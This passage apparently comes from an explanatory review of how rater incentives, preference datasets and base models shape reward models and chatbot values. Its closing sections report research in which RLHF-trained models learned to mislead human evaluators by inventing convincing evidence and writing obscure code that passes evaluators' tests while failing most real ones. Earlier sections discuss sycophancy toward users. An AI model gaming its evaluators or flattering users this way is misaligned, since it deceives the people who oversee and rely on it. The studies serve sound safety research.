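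The results are similar for election-related posts. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), the strongest link was between workers' political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Squaring that figure suggests that ideology accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in that label. Only 34 workers took part, so a few unusual workers could have had a large effect on the result.

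Raters' values can have large effects on their answers even when demographic effects are small. *Who and What?* (2026) finds that much of the variation may come from how particular people respond to particular items. Two women of the same age and politics may disagree about the feeding-tube replies because one has nursed a dying parent, and a demographic survey would miss the reason.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine workers, most of whom prioritised meeting the requester's expectations, which determined whether they got paid, over their own values. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the survey results, because workers' own attitudes may shape their guesses about what the requester wants. Such guesses can be stable. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people labelled statements more consistently when they answered as they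 thought most other workers would.

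## What preference datasets and reward models reward

Stable guesses like these should leave a pattern across thousands of labels, and so should values that many raters share or a common bias toward bullet points. Researchers can search public preference datasets for such patterns without knowing anything about the individual raters, but finding out what caused a pattern is much harder.

### Reading preferences out of a dataset

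In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, and then worked in three steps.

The first step finds the ways in which paired replies tend to differ. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracting one list from the other gives a representation of how the replies differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four per pair. Because of this limit, the features it learns are differences that recur across many pairs, such as one reply using emojis when the other doesn't.

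These features start as numbers, so the second step labels them in words. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the two replies differ. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't correlate with its values.

Raters' choices enter only in the third step, a logistic regression for each feature:

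P(A beats B) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z measures how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with raters' choices between replies of equal length. Without ℓ, a feature such as "gives concrete steps" might predict choices only because replies with concrete steps are longer. Movva and colleagues then convert β into a change in win rate. In PRISM, for example, answering a question about abortion with substantive information raises a reply's win rate by 11 percentage points.

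The first two steps also show what a dataset cannot measure. Annotators for PRISM and for a newer dataset, Community Alignment, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and vary mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's replies vary more in content. They came from a single model that the researchers asked for four replies with diverse values. If both replies about the feeding tube avoid a verdict, no rater can express a preference for a reply that gives one, whatever her values or pay.

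### What the predictions leave out

Movva and colleagues tested how much the named features explain by using them to predict choices. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where A won than to a randomly chosen case where B won. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672, while reward models trained on the same choices averaged 0.766.

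The gap between those two figures represents patterns that a reward model can learn but a few short phrases miss, such as whether a reply suits its prompt. The gap varies widely between datasets. On votes from LMArena, a public site also known as Chatbot Arena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716. On HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. The features therefore capture most of what a reward model learns from LMArena but less than a third of what it learns from HH-RLHF.

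The gap between 0.766 and 1 is harder to interpret. If 77% of raters favoured the same reply in every pair, even a predictor that always picked the favourite would score only 0.77, so the reward models might already be close to the limit. If raters agree more than that, the models are missing something. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found signs that some models do miss something. Ten language models stayed below 0.74 on HH-RLHF, but the best reached 0.84 after the researchers added four simple measurements: the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt.

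Rater incentives could make labels harder to predict if raters choose at random, or easier to predict if they rely on the same shortcut. AUC therefore can't show on its own whether raters were careless or expressing their values.

### Refusals among paid workers and unpaid visitors

The datasets differ most clearly on harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, a reply that engages with a violent or illegal request has a win rate 14 points lower. In LMArena, a reply that refuses the user's request has a win rate 31 points lower, the largest effect of any feature there. Movva and colleagues checked the pairs in which that feature was strongest and found that most of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests.

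An incentive explanation is easy to construct. Crowdworkers with pay at stake choose the refusal because nobody will fault them for it, while visitors with nothing to lose choose what they like. But the two datasets differ in much more than pay:

| | HH-RLHF | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Crowdworkers | Anyone who visits the site |
| Pay | Paid | Unpaid |
| Instructions | Pick the more helpful and honest reply or, in a separate task, the more harmful one | Vote for either reply, a tie, or "both are bad" |
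| Prompts | Requests for help or, in the separate task, attempts to provoke harm | Whatever the visitor wants to ask |

The instructions alone could produce much of the contrast. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how some workers tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and then had to pick the more harmful of two. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that the developers trained a preference model to give more harmful replies lower scores, so choosing the robbery plan counted against it. Part of the 14-point effect may show only that workers could recognise harm when asked to. If they feared a bad review, that fear would have led them to choose the harmful reply, and Anthropic's decision to give the chosen reply a lower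 score turned that choice into a preference for refusing.

The prompts also affect how raters judge refusals. A worker who asks how to rob a bank doesn't want to rob one, so she loses nothing when the model refuses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to LMArena write their own prompts and vote without knowing which models they are comparing. Many of the strongest examples in Movva and colleagues' study are requests for sexual or lurid stories, and a refusal denies the visitor something she wants.

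People who seek out a site for testing chatbots may also be unusually impatient with refusals. Carelessness among visitors seems a less likely explanation, because their votes agreed well with those of expert raters (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

Two datasets that differ in pay, population, instructions and prompts can't show which difference is responsible. The other datasets provide only weak evidence. Preferences on LMArena and Reddit, where people vote without being recruited, are often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, which use recruited annotators. Flippant jokes make a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters favor an informal tone, which PRISM's annotators dislike most. Recruited raters may worry that rewarding a joke will look unprofessional. But people also go to Reddit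 partly to be amused, so the groups differ in their reasons for voting as well as in pay.

Movva and colleagues showed that the labels causally affect the reward model. They took the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a reward model on the altered data. Swapping the labels raised its accuracy on a safety benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing scores 25%. Its performance on other tasks, including mathematics and following instructions, barely changed. The swaps also shifted the site's Elo ratings by at least 50 points for 16 of 30 models.

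A small set of votes was enough to make the reward model favour unsafe replies. The experiment doesn't show why visitors cast those votes. It also doesn't show whether the researchers corrected mistakes or overruled people's values. If the goal is to capture what visitors want from a chatbot, the original labels may have been accurate.

### Length, lists and other quick cues

The incentive account best explains preferences for features that a rater can judge at a glance. A rater paid by the task can see that a reply is long or has headings before reading it. Headings, lists and bold text raise a reply's win rate on LMArena by 19 points, even after adjusting for length. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers the win rate by 48 points.

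Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested such cues more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the feature, so both versions were model rewrites and otherwise differed as little as possible. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 sampled pairs per feature.

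The reward models relied on these features much more than people did. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. The models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, where models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and people mostly did too.

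The reward models' training data contained weaker versions of some of these preferences. When only one reply in a pair used list formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can turn a modest preference into a near-certain one. If lists win 65.5% of comparisons, the model fits a score gap of about 0.64 in their favour. When two replies are otherwise identical, that gap ranks the list first every time, just as a gap of 5 would. Training the language model then magnifies the preference further. With the weak penalty used in earlier examples (β = 0.1), a gap of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a list by about 600. How often a chatbot uses lists is therefore a poor measure of how strongly its raters preferred them.

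Jargon is the best candidate here for a shortcut that raters stop using when they read carefully. It had a slight advantage in the training data, but the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study liked it less. They had to justify every choice in writing, could do at most three comparisons per study, and knew that the researchers would reject careless work, all of which gave them reason to pay attention. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a different explanation, that isolating a feature makes it easier to notice. Both the conditions and the replies changed, so either explanation could be right.

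Rater incentives explain the preference for formatting less well than they first appear to. LMArena's visitors like formatting even though they aren't paid. One Community Alignment annotator, choosing between descriptions of a bike tour, said a list made the planned route easier to read and understand, which is a good reason to prefer it. Annotators also disagree about formatting more than about any other feature that Movva and colleagues measured in that dataset, and an estimated 18% of them prefer paragraphs. A shared incentive to work fast would not by itself explain this disagreement. Some annotators may find prose easier to read.

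Raters can also favour a cue because they don't see the effect of its repetition. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that raters and open reward models favour replies containing the phrase "rather than". They conjecture that recent models overuse the phrase because one such contrast can make a reply sound precise, and a rater who sees one short reply doesn't experience the annoyance of meeting it throughout a text. If they are right, even a conscientious rater with unlimited time would produce the same distortion.

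### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy has been the standard example of a bad behavior that models learn from raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, then used those features to predict which reply raters had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

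Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states a common misconception, and asked crowdworkers to choose between a correction and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. They had not written the prompts, so the agreeable reply did not flatter them, and they had no internet access. When they chose that reply, a likely reason is that they couldn't tell it was wrong.

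A reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure reflects the effect of fuller answers as well as agreement, because the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

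Earlier analyses of preference data made little allowance for the fact that agreeing with a user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and LMArena and 52% in Community Alignment. In many cases the preference was strongest where the user was right. This weakens the claim that raters generally reward flattery, but a reward model may still learn to favor agreement from cases where it was warranted and then favor it where it isn't.

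The results for mistaken moral and interpersonal claims are the most relevant to value judgments. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply won than the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
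| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

LMArena's unpaid visitors favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than the crowdworkers did. As the user's claim became more consequential, the preference for agreement roughly doubled on LMArena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell in HH-RLHF from 12.5 to 2.9. Unlike a paid rater, the daughter in the feeding-tube case might want more reassurance the more her decision mattered.

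These results are some evidence against the claim that pay produces sycophancy, but they don't show that pay prevents it, because the same differences in population, instructions and prompts complicate this comparison. The categories also involve judgment, since a language model classified which moral claims were invalid. In validation tests, its labels matched people's verdicts on inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time, but those tests pooled all kinds of claims rather than testing moral claims separately. Whether sycophancy in the data makes the trained model sycophantic also depends on the rest of training.

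### Intended and unintended lessons

A developer who trains on preference data hopes the reward model will learn some features and ignore others. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) calls the first kind target features and the second kind spoiler features. In HH-RLHF, the targets are helpfulness and harmlessness, and the spoilers include eloquence and positive tone. The study compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on those plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points of reward each feature added when the others stayed the same.

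Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, and afterwards it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If HH-RLHF's labels had mainly recorded whatever looked good at a glance, the reward for eloquence should have grown. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a correlation in a single dataset, because the added training data is the main thing that changed. It doesn't show that the workers valued harmlessness for its own sake, since many had instructions to look for harm.

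After training, the reward model still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs it compared. In the rest, it agreed with the human label 86% of the time where the reward model had agreed with the label both before and after training, but only 34% of the time where the reward model had disagreed both times. The two models may have been right that these pairs were mislabelled. They may also have learned similar assumptions from similar text, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the human raters were wrong.

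Tone had a smaller influence. Revel and colleagues had another language model reword a sample of the texts while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When a rejected reply became more positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to favouring it rose by about 12%. Hurried raters might also favour a cheerful tone, but the study can't show that the reward model's sensitivity to tone came from them, because the model had also learned from other data.

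### Whose opinions reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to questions from US public opinion polls, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the ranking of groups by closeness was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

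Elle's study doesn't compare the models with the people who labelled their training data, so it doesn't test whether the raters explain the result, either because they came from those groups or because they gave the answers they thought an employer wanted. Similar rankings could also come from the base language models, which influence what reward models favour. The method may contribute too. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score produces nearly equal percentages, and these will resemble whichever groups are most evenly divided. Groups with more extreme political ideologies ranked among the worst matches, as one would expect if this were happening.

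Reward models are less consistent with one another on stereotypes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models favour statements that go against stereotypes about race and religion, but favour stereotypes about gender and profession. An average across these topics can therefore be near zero even when a model has two opposite biases. The direction of bias also differs between models. An explanation based on incentives that most raters share would have to account for these differences between topics and models.

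### Which preferences incentives could explain

Length, formatting and perhaps jargon fit the incentive account best, because a rater can finish sooner by judging by them. But none of the studies varied raters' pay or deadlines, so the datasets show only that these features would be convenient shortcuts.

Raters tend to penalise evasive replies, which is not what we would expect if they chose caution to protect themselves from auditors. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers a reply's win rate by 14 points. PRISM's annotators penalise a refusal to give an opinion on a controversial topic by the same amount, and firmly opinionated replies by 8 points. They seem to want a chatbot to engage with a hard question without telling people what to think. On the feeding tube question, this preference might favour Reply B, which discusses both sides without giving a verdict.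 The win rates would be the same whether a rater sincerely preferred balanced answers or had learned that they pass review.

Some apparent values come from neither source. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers a reply's win rate by 34 points, probably because the annotators were rejecting irrelevant answers. When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons, they found replies that raised sustainability when nobody had asked about it. One person wanted ideas for an elegant outfit and received advice about renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Another asked how to build a website and was told about the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist.

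Even so, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that didn't cause raters' choices. A reward model trained on this data could give lower scores to answers about energy policy that raise environmental considerations, which matter there, although no rater disliked them and no employer paid anyone to reject them.

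## Training experiments that trace values to the base model

A reward model starts as a language model, so it can have biases that didn't come from the raters' labels. Researchers can isolate these biases by training different base models on the same comparisons. The raters, their pay and their audits are then the same for every model, so they can't explain any differences between the results.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

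Christian and colleagues began with ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. They gave each one 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. A typical version was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models scored possible answers from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One contains words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and communion, such as "love" and "family". The other covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

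The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect what the models favour and not just which words are common. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Llama-based ranking would place agency words higher than a randomly chosen Gemma-based one about 61% of the time.

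This difference in emphasis is moderate. The top ten answers from Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words, 3.7 against 2.3 on average. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and zero agency words. The second dictionary gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both the best and the worst thing, so they may score those words highly whatever the question.

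The ten models came from several developers, whose data and methods could also have differed. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same split in the base models, and found it in the probabilities that a Llama and a Gemma model assigned to 82 nouns. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained. Instruction-tuned models may already have learned from human preferences, so the pretrained versions are better evidence that the split began before that learning.

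A second test used the formula for the trained model in reverse. Given two models, the formula can be solved for the reward that would turn the first into the second, which is β × log(q/p) plus a constant, where p and q are the probabilities they give to a word. This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever say, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average probability, leaving out β and the constant:

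score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 60%, the score is 0.35 × 1.79, or about 0.63. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion scores almost zero. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score among about 85,000 words and word fragments, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

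### Training on identical comparisons

In the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues turned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion into reward models. They trained both on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons, with the same settings. Every 1,000 training steps, they used both models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever.

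The gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints and then stabilised without closing. Each step used 16 comparisons, so the narrowing ended before either model had gone through the whole dataset once. The labels did influence both models. They raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers". In the Llama-based model, they raised the scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered the score for "accuracy".

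More training data narrowed the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. In runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to offset most of that difference. But a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from the other two after the largest run. Another research group trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a striking gap remained. Their method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

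Rater incentives can't explain these gaps. But the experiment measures only how the reward models differ, so it can't show how much of what they have in common came from the raters. If raters had favored cautious replies because they feared audits, and both models had learned that preference equally, the comparison would not have revealed it.

### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Starting models also differ in how they balance honesty against kindness. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used short scenes in which, for example, someone who baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The model is told the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks what the expert would say from eight phrases. The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gives to conveying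 the truth, to making the listener feel good, and to how the speaker comes across.

One study trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on two feedback datasets with two algorithms, for eight combinations in all. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Training on HH-RLHF, which has human labels, led the models to put more weight on the listener's feelings, while training on UltraFeedback, which has AI-generated feedback, led them to put more weight on information. Yet Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with every combination of dataset and algorithm. Their developers had already fine-tuned both models, so pretraining may not be the only source of this difference.

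In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed four Llama and Qwen models from the end of pretraining onwards. They fine-tuned the models first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preference data. During training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training on example conversations had a large and early effect on the models' stances. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points in the smaller Llama model, and the change was nearly complete within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised it by only one point but made supportive answers 15 points more likely. The models were adopting the stance of most of the relevant examples, which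 was neutral in WildChat and supportive in Alpaca.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed little, but their figures are mixed. With UltraFeedback, one algorithm made supportive answers about climate change 27 points more likely, while another made them only one point more likely. Still, the changes were generally small, plausibly because, as they suggest, the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style.

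Researchers created pairs of replies in which one supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive reply always won, direct preference optimization made a supportive stance on immigration 53 points more likely. PPO, an older algorithm, left that likelihood unchanged, though a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model allowed larger shifts. Rater incentives are therefore unlikely to change a model's stance much when raters compare replies that take the same stance.

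Rater incentives could still have an effect through the example conversations. GPT-3.5 was itself trained on human feedback, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to that model's tendencies. If raters' caution contributed to those tendencies, a new model could learn the caution by imitating GPT-3.5, without being trained on any raters' labels.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the effects of different pretraining, which *Value Drifts* doesn't do. They tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as favouring a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data as well as their own. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The biases are mostly errors of reasoning, so the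 result is only indirect evidence about values.

Most of these training experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Versions with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the released versions on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on coding tasks and choices in alignment dilemmas. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

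### How easily labels can override the base model

Labels can have a much larger effect when they address a contested question directly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They varied the share of training examples that matched each group from 0% to 100%. The answers of three pretrained models from different families all shifted with this share, and on questions covered in training, the models exaggerated it. If 70% of the examples matched one group, the models generally sided with that group more than 70% of the time.

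This supports the weak incentive account. If audits pushed a modest majority of labels on end-of-life questions one way, the trained model could lean further that way than the raters did. Removing an existing leaning was harder. When a model already favoured one group, direct preference optimization on evenly balanced examples changed that preference little.

A few examples can also outweigh a large amount of earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning decisions with ones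 that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons, but 164 examples had a large effect here, probably because those examples dealt with exactly the choice that the test measured. Ordinary preference data seldom involves a choice between freedom and love. If this explanation is right, the base model's leanings matter most on questions that the labels don't settle.

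The shipping experiment is also a reason to be cautious about one-word answers. In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often, although one usually followed it and the other usually didn't. A reward model's highest-scoring word may be a similarly poor guide to the advice a chatbot gives about a feeding tube. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work in which longer answers showed the same qualitative pattern as single words, but those longer answers were still only a few words long.

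### Moral judgments without rater labels

If a base model already contains common moral judgments, researchers should be able to draw them out without asking any raters. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* with four pretrained models: two versions of Llama, one Mistral and one OLMo. They used internal coherence maximization, an algorithm that has a model label a set of claims as true or false by looking for labels that fit together.

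The algorithm starts with random labels on a few claims. It then proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one, and scores the whole set. The score rises when the model can easily predict each label from the others, and falls when labels contradict one another. For example, one claim might be that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. If the model assigns "false" a probability of 90% given the other labels, that label contributes log 0.9, or −0.11, to the score, while "true" would contribute −2.30. The algorithm keeps changes that raise the total score, but occasionally accepts one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck.

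| Benchmark | Items | Source of the expected answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm Bank | 2,024 everyday moral claims | Crowdsourced judgments | At least 81% correct for every model |
| ETHICS | 4,096 items on common sense, duty, justice and utility | Crowdworkers and Reddit votes | For the smallest Llama, common sense rose from 65% to 86% and utility from 52% to 60% |
| Human rights | 8,094 statements pairing 38 rights with 213 groups | Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Errors fell from 12.0% to 4.1% on average |

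The table shows improvements over asking the same pretrained models directly. On Norm Bank, the algorithm also beat the chatbot versions of all four models. Fine-tuning a model on its own labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning it on human labels for three of the four models. Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a reward model on labels the algorithm generated, and used it to train a chat assistant. This assistant won 71.7% of comparisons against one whose reward model was trained on human labels.

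The human-rights result is the least convincing. Each right has the same expected answer for all 213 groups, which favours an algorithm that rewards consistency. Some statements are also about the rights people have in practice. The answer that people in a dictatorship have no right to a fair trial may describe their situation correctly, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Error rates were much lower when the statements were about the rights people should have.

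The other two benchmarks measure agreement with people, including paid crowdworkers, so they can't show that the models are right. They do make it less likely that those workers' answers came only from their working conditions, since a model can arrive at most of the same answers from text. But ETHICS had been public since 2020, so some of its answers may have been in the text the models learned from. Its creators also discarded ambiguous items, for example by requiring four out of five workers to agree, and would probably have discarded the feeding-tube question.

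Labels that fit together may reflect the wrong feature on divisive questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods, including one that needs less compute than internal coherence maximization and that earlier work had found about as accurate. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The confidence of the methods' labels was also about as high for political opinions as for maths problems. Such a method might sort replies about feeding tubes by whether their language is religious or secular and present the result as a moral judgment.

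### Authors with incentives of their own

The strong incentive account can't explain why identical labels produce reward models with different leanings, or how pretrained models can reproduce common moral verdicts without any raters. Pretraining is an alternative explanation for both. The weak account is still possible, because the labels also changed the models' leanings, and none of these experiments measured how much of that change came from pay or audits.

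A defender of the strong account could reply that the people who wrote the pretraining text had incentives too. Newspapers want readers, Reddit users want votes, and a hospital's leaflet on tube feeding may be as cautious as Reply B because a lawyer checked it. This is fair, but it is no longer a claim about raters and needs its own evidence. The defender would have to show that these people would have written the same things regardless of the merits. That is harder to show for nurses, philosophers and grieving relatives, who write for different reasons, than for raters who all work under one set of audits.

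The incentives of earlier raters can also affect a model through training text that chatbots wrote, even if the text contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with a known political, educational or religious leaning answer 5,000 ordinary questions, such as maths problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired some of the same leaning. So a developer who removed all chatbot opinions from the training text might still pass on what earlier raters had taught those chatbots.

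Tracing a judgment to pretraining doesn't show that the judgment depends on what is right, either. The reward model's ranking of freedom and love changes when a developer switches from Llama to Gemma, but the right answer, whatever it is, doesn't, so the ranking depends partly on something else. The daughter might hear more about her father's freedom to refuse treatment from a chatbot built on one model, and more about caring for him from one built on the other, even if the same raters had helped to train both.

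## Training experiments on pleasing the rater instead of being right

Some researchers have compared how often people approve of a model's answers with how often the answers are right, before and after training. Most of them use tasks with known answers so they can count the wrong answers that people accept.

### Why training favours what evaluators can see

Training can reward one reply over another only if the scorer can tell them apart. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly, makes mistakes that an evaluator notices on 60%, and makes mistakes that she misses on the other 20%. She approves the correct answers and the ones with hidden mistakes. If strong training removes every answer she rejects, the other two kinds remain equally common because they earn the same reward, so each now makes up half of the answers. Accuracy has risen from 20% to 50%, but she now approves every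 wrong answer, compared with a quarter of them before training.

The result is worse if the hidden mistakes are slightly more appealing than the correct answers, perhaps because they agree with the user. If 55% of evaluators prefer the mistakes, the reward gap is 0.2. With the weak penalty from earlier examples (β = 0.1), training then multiplies the odds of a hidden mistake over a correct answer by about 7.4. Only 12% of answers are correct, fewer than before training, yet evaluators still approve all of them. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. A preference five points above an even split is realistic, since single features in Sharma and colleagues' analysis had effects of up to about six points.

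### Wrong answers that convinced people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect with human evaluators and two models of about 7 billion parameters. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited on Upwork, a freelance site, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, enough time to read perhaps a fifth of the passage. They were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

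Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

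| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False positive rate | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model, still using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on its programs.

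The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but tended to fail the evaluator's first test.

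When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from the mismatch between the reward and correctness, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### How much of the result came from bugs

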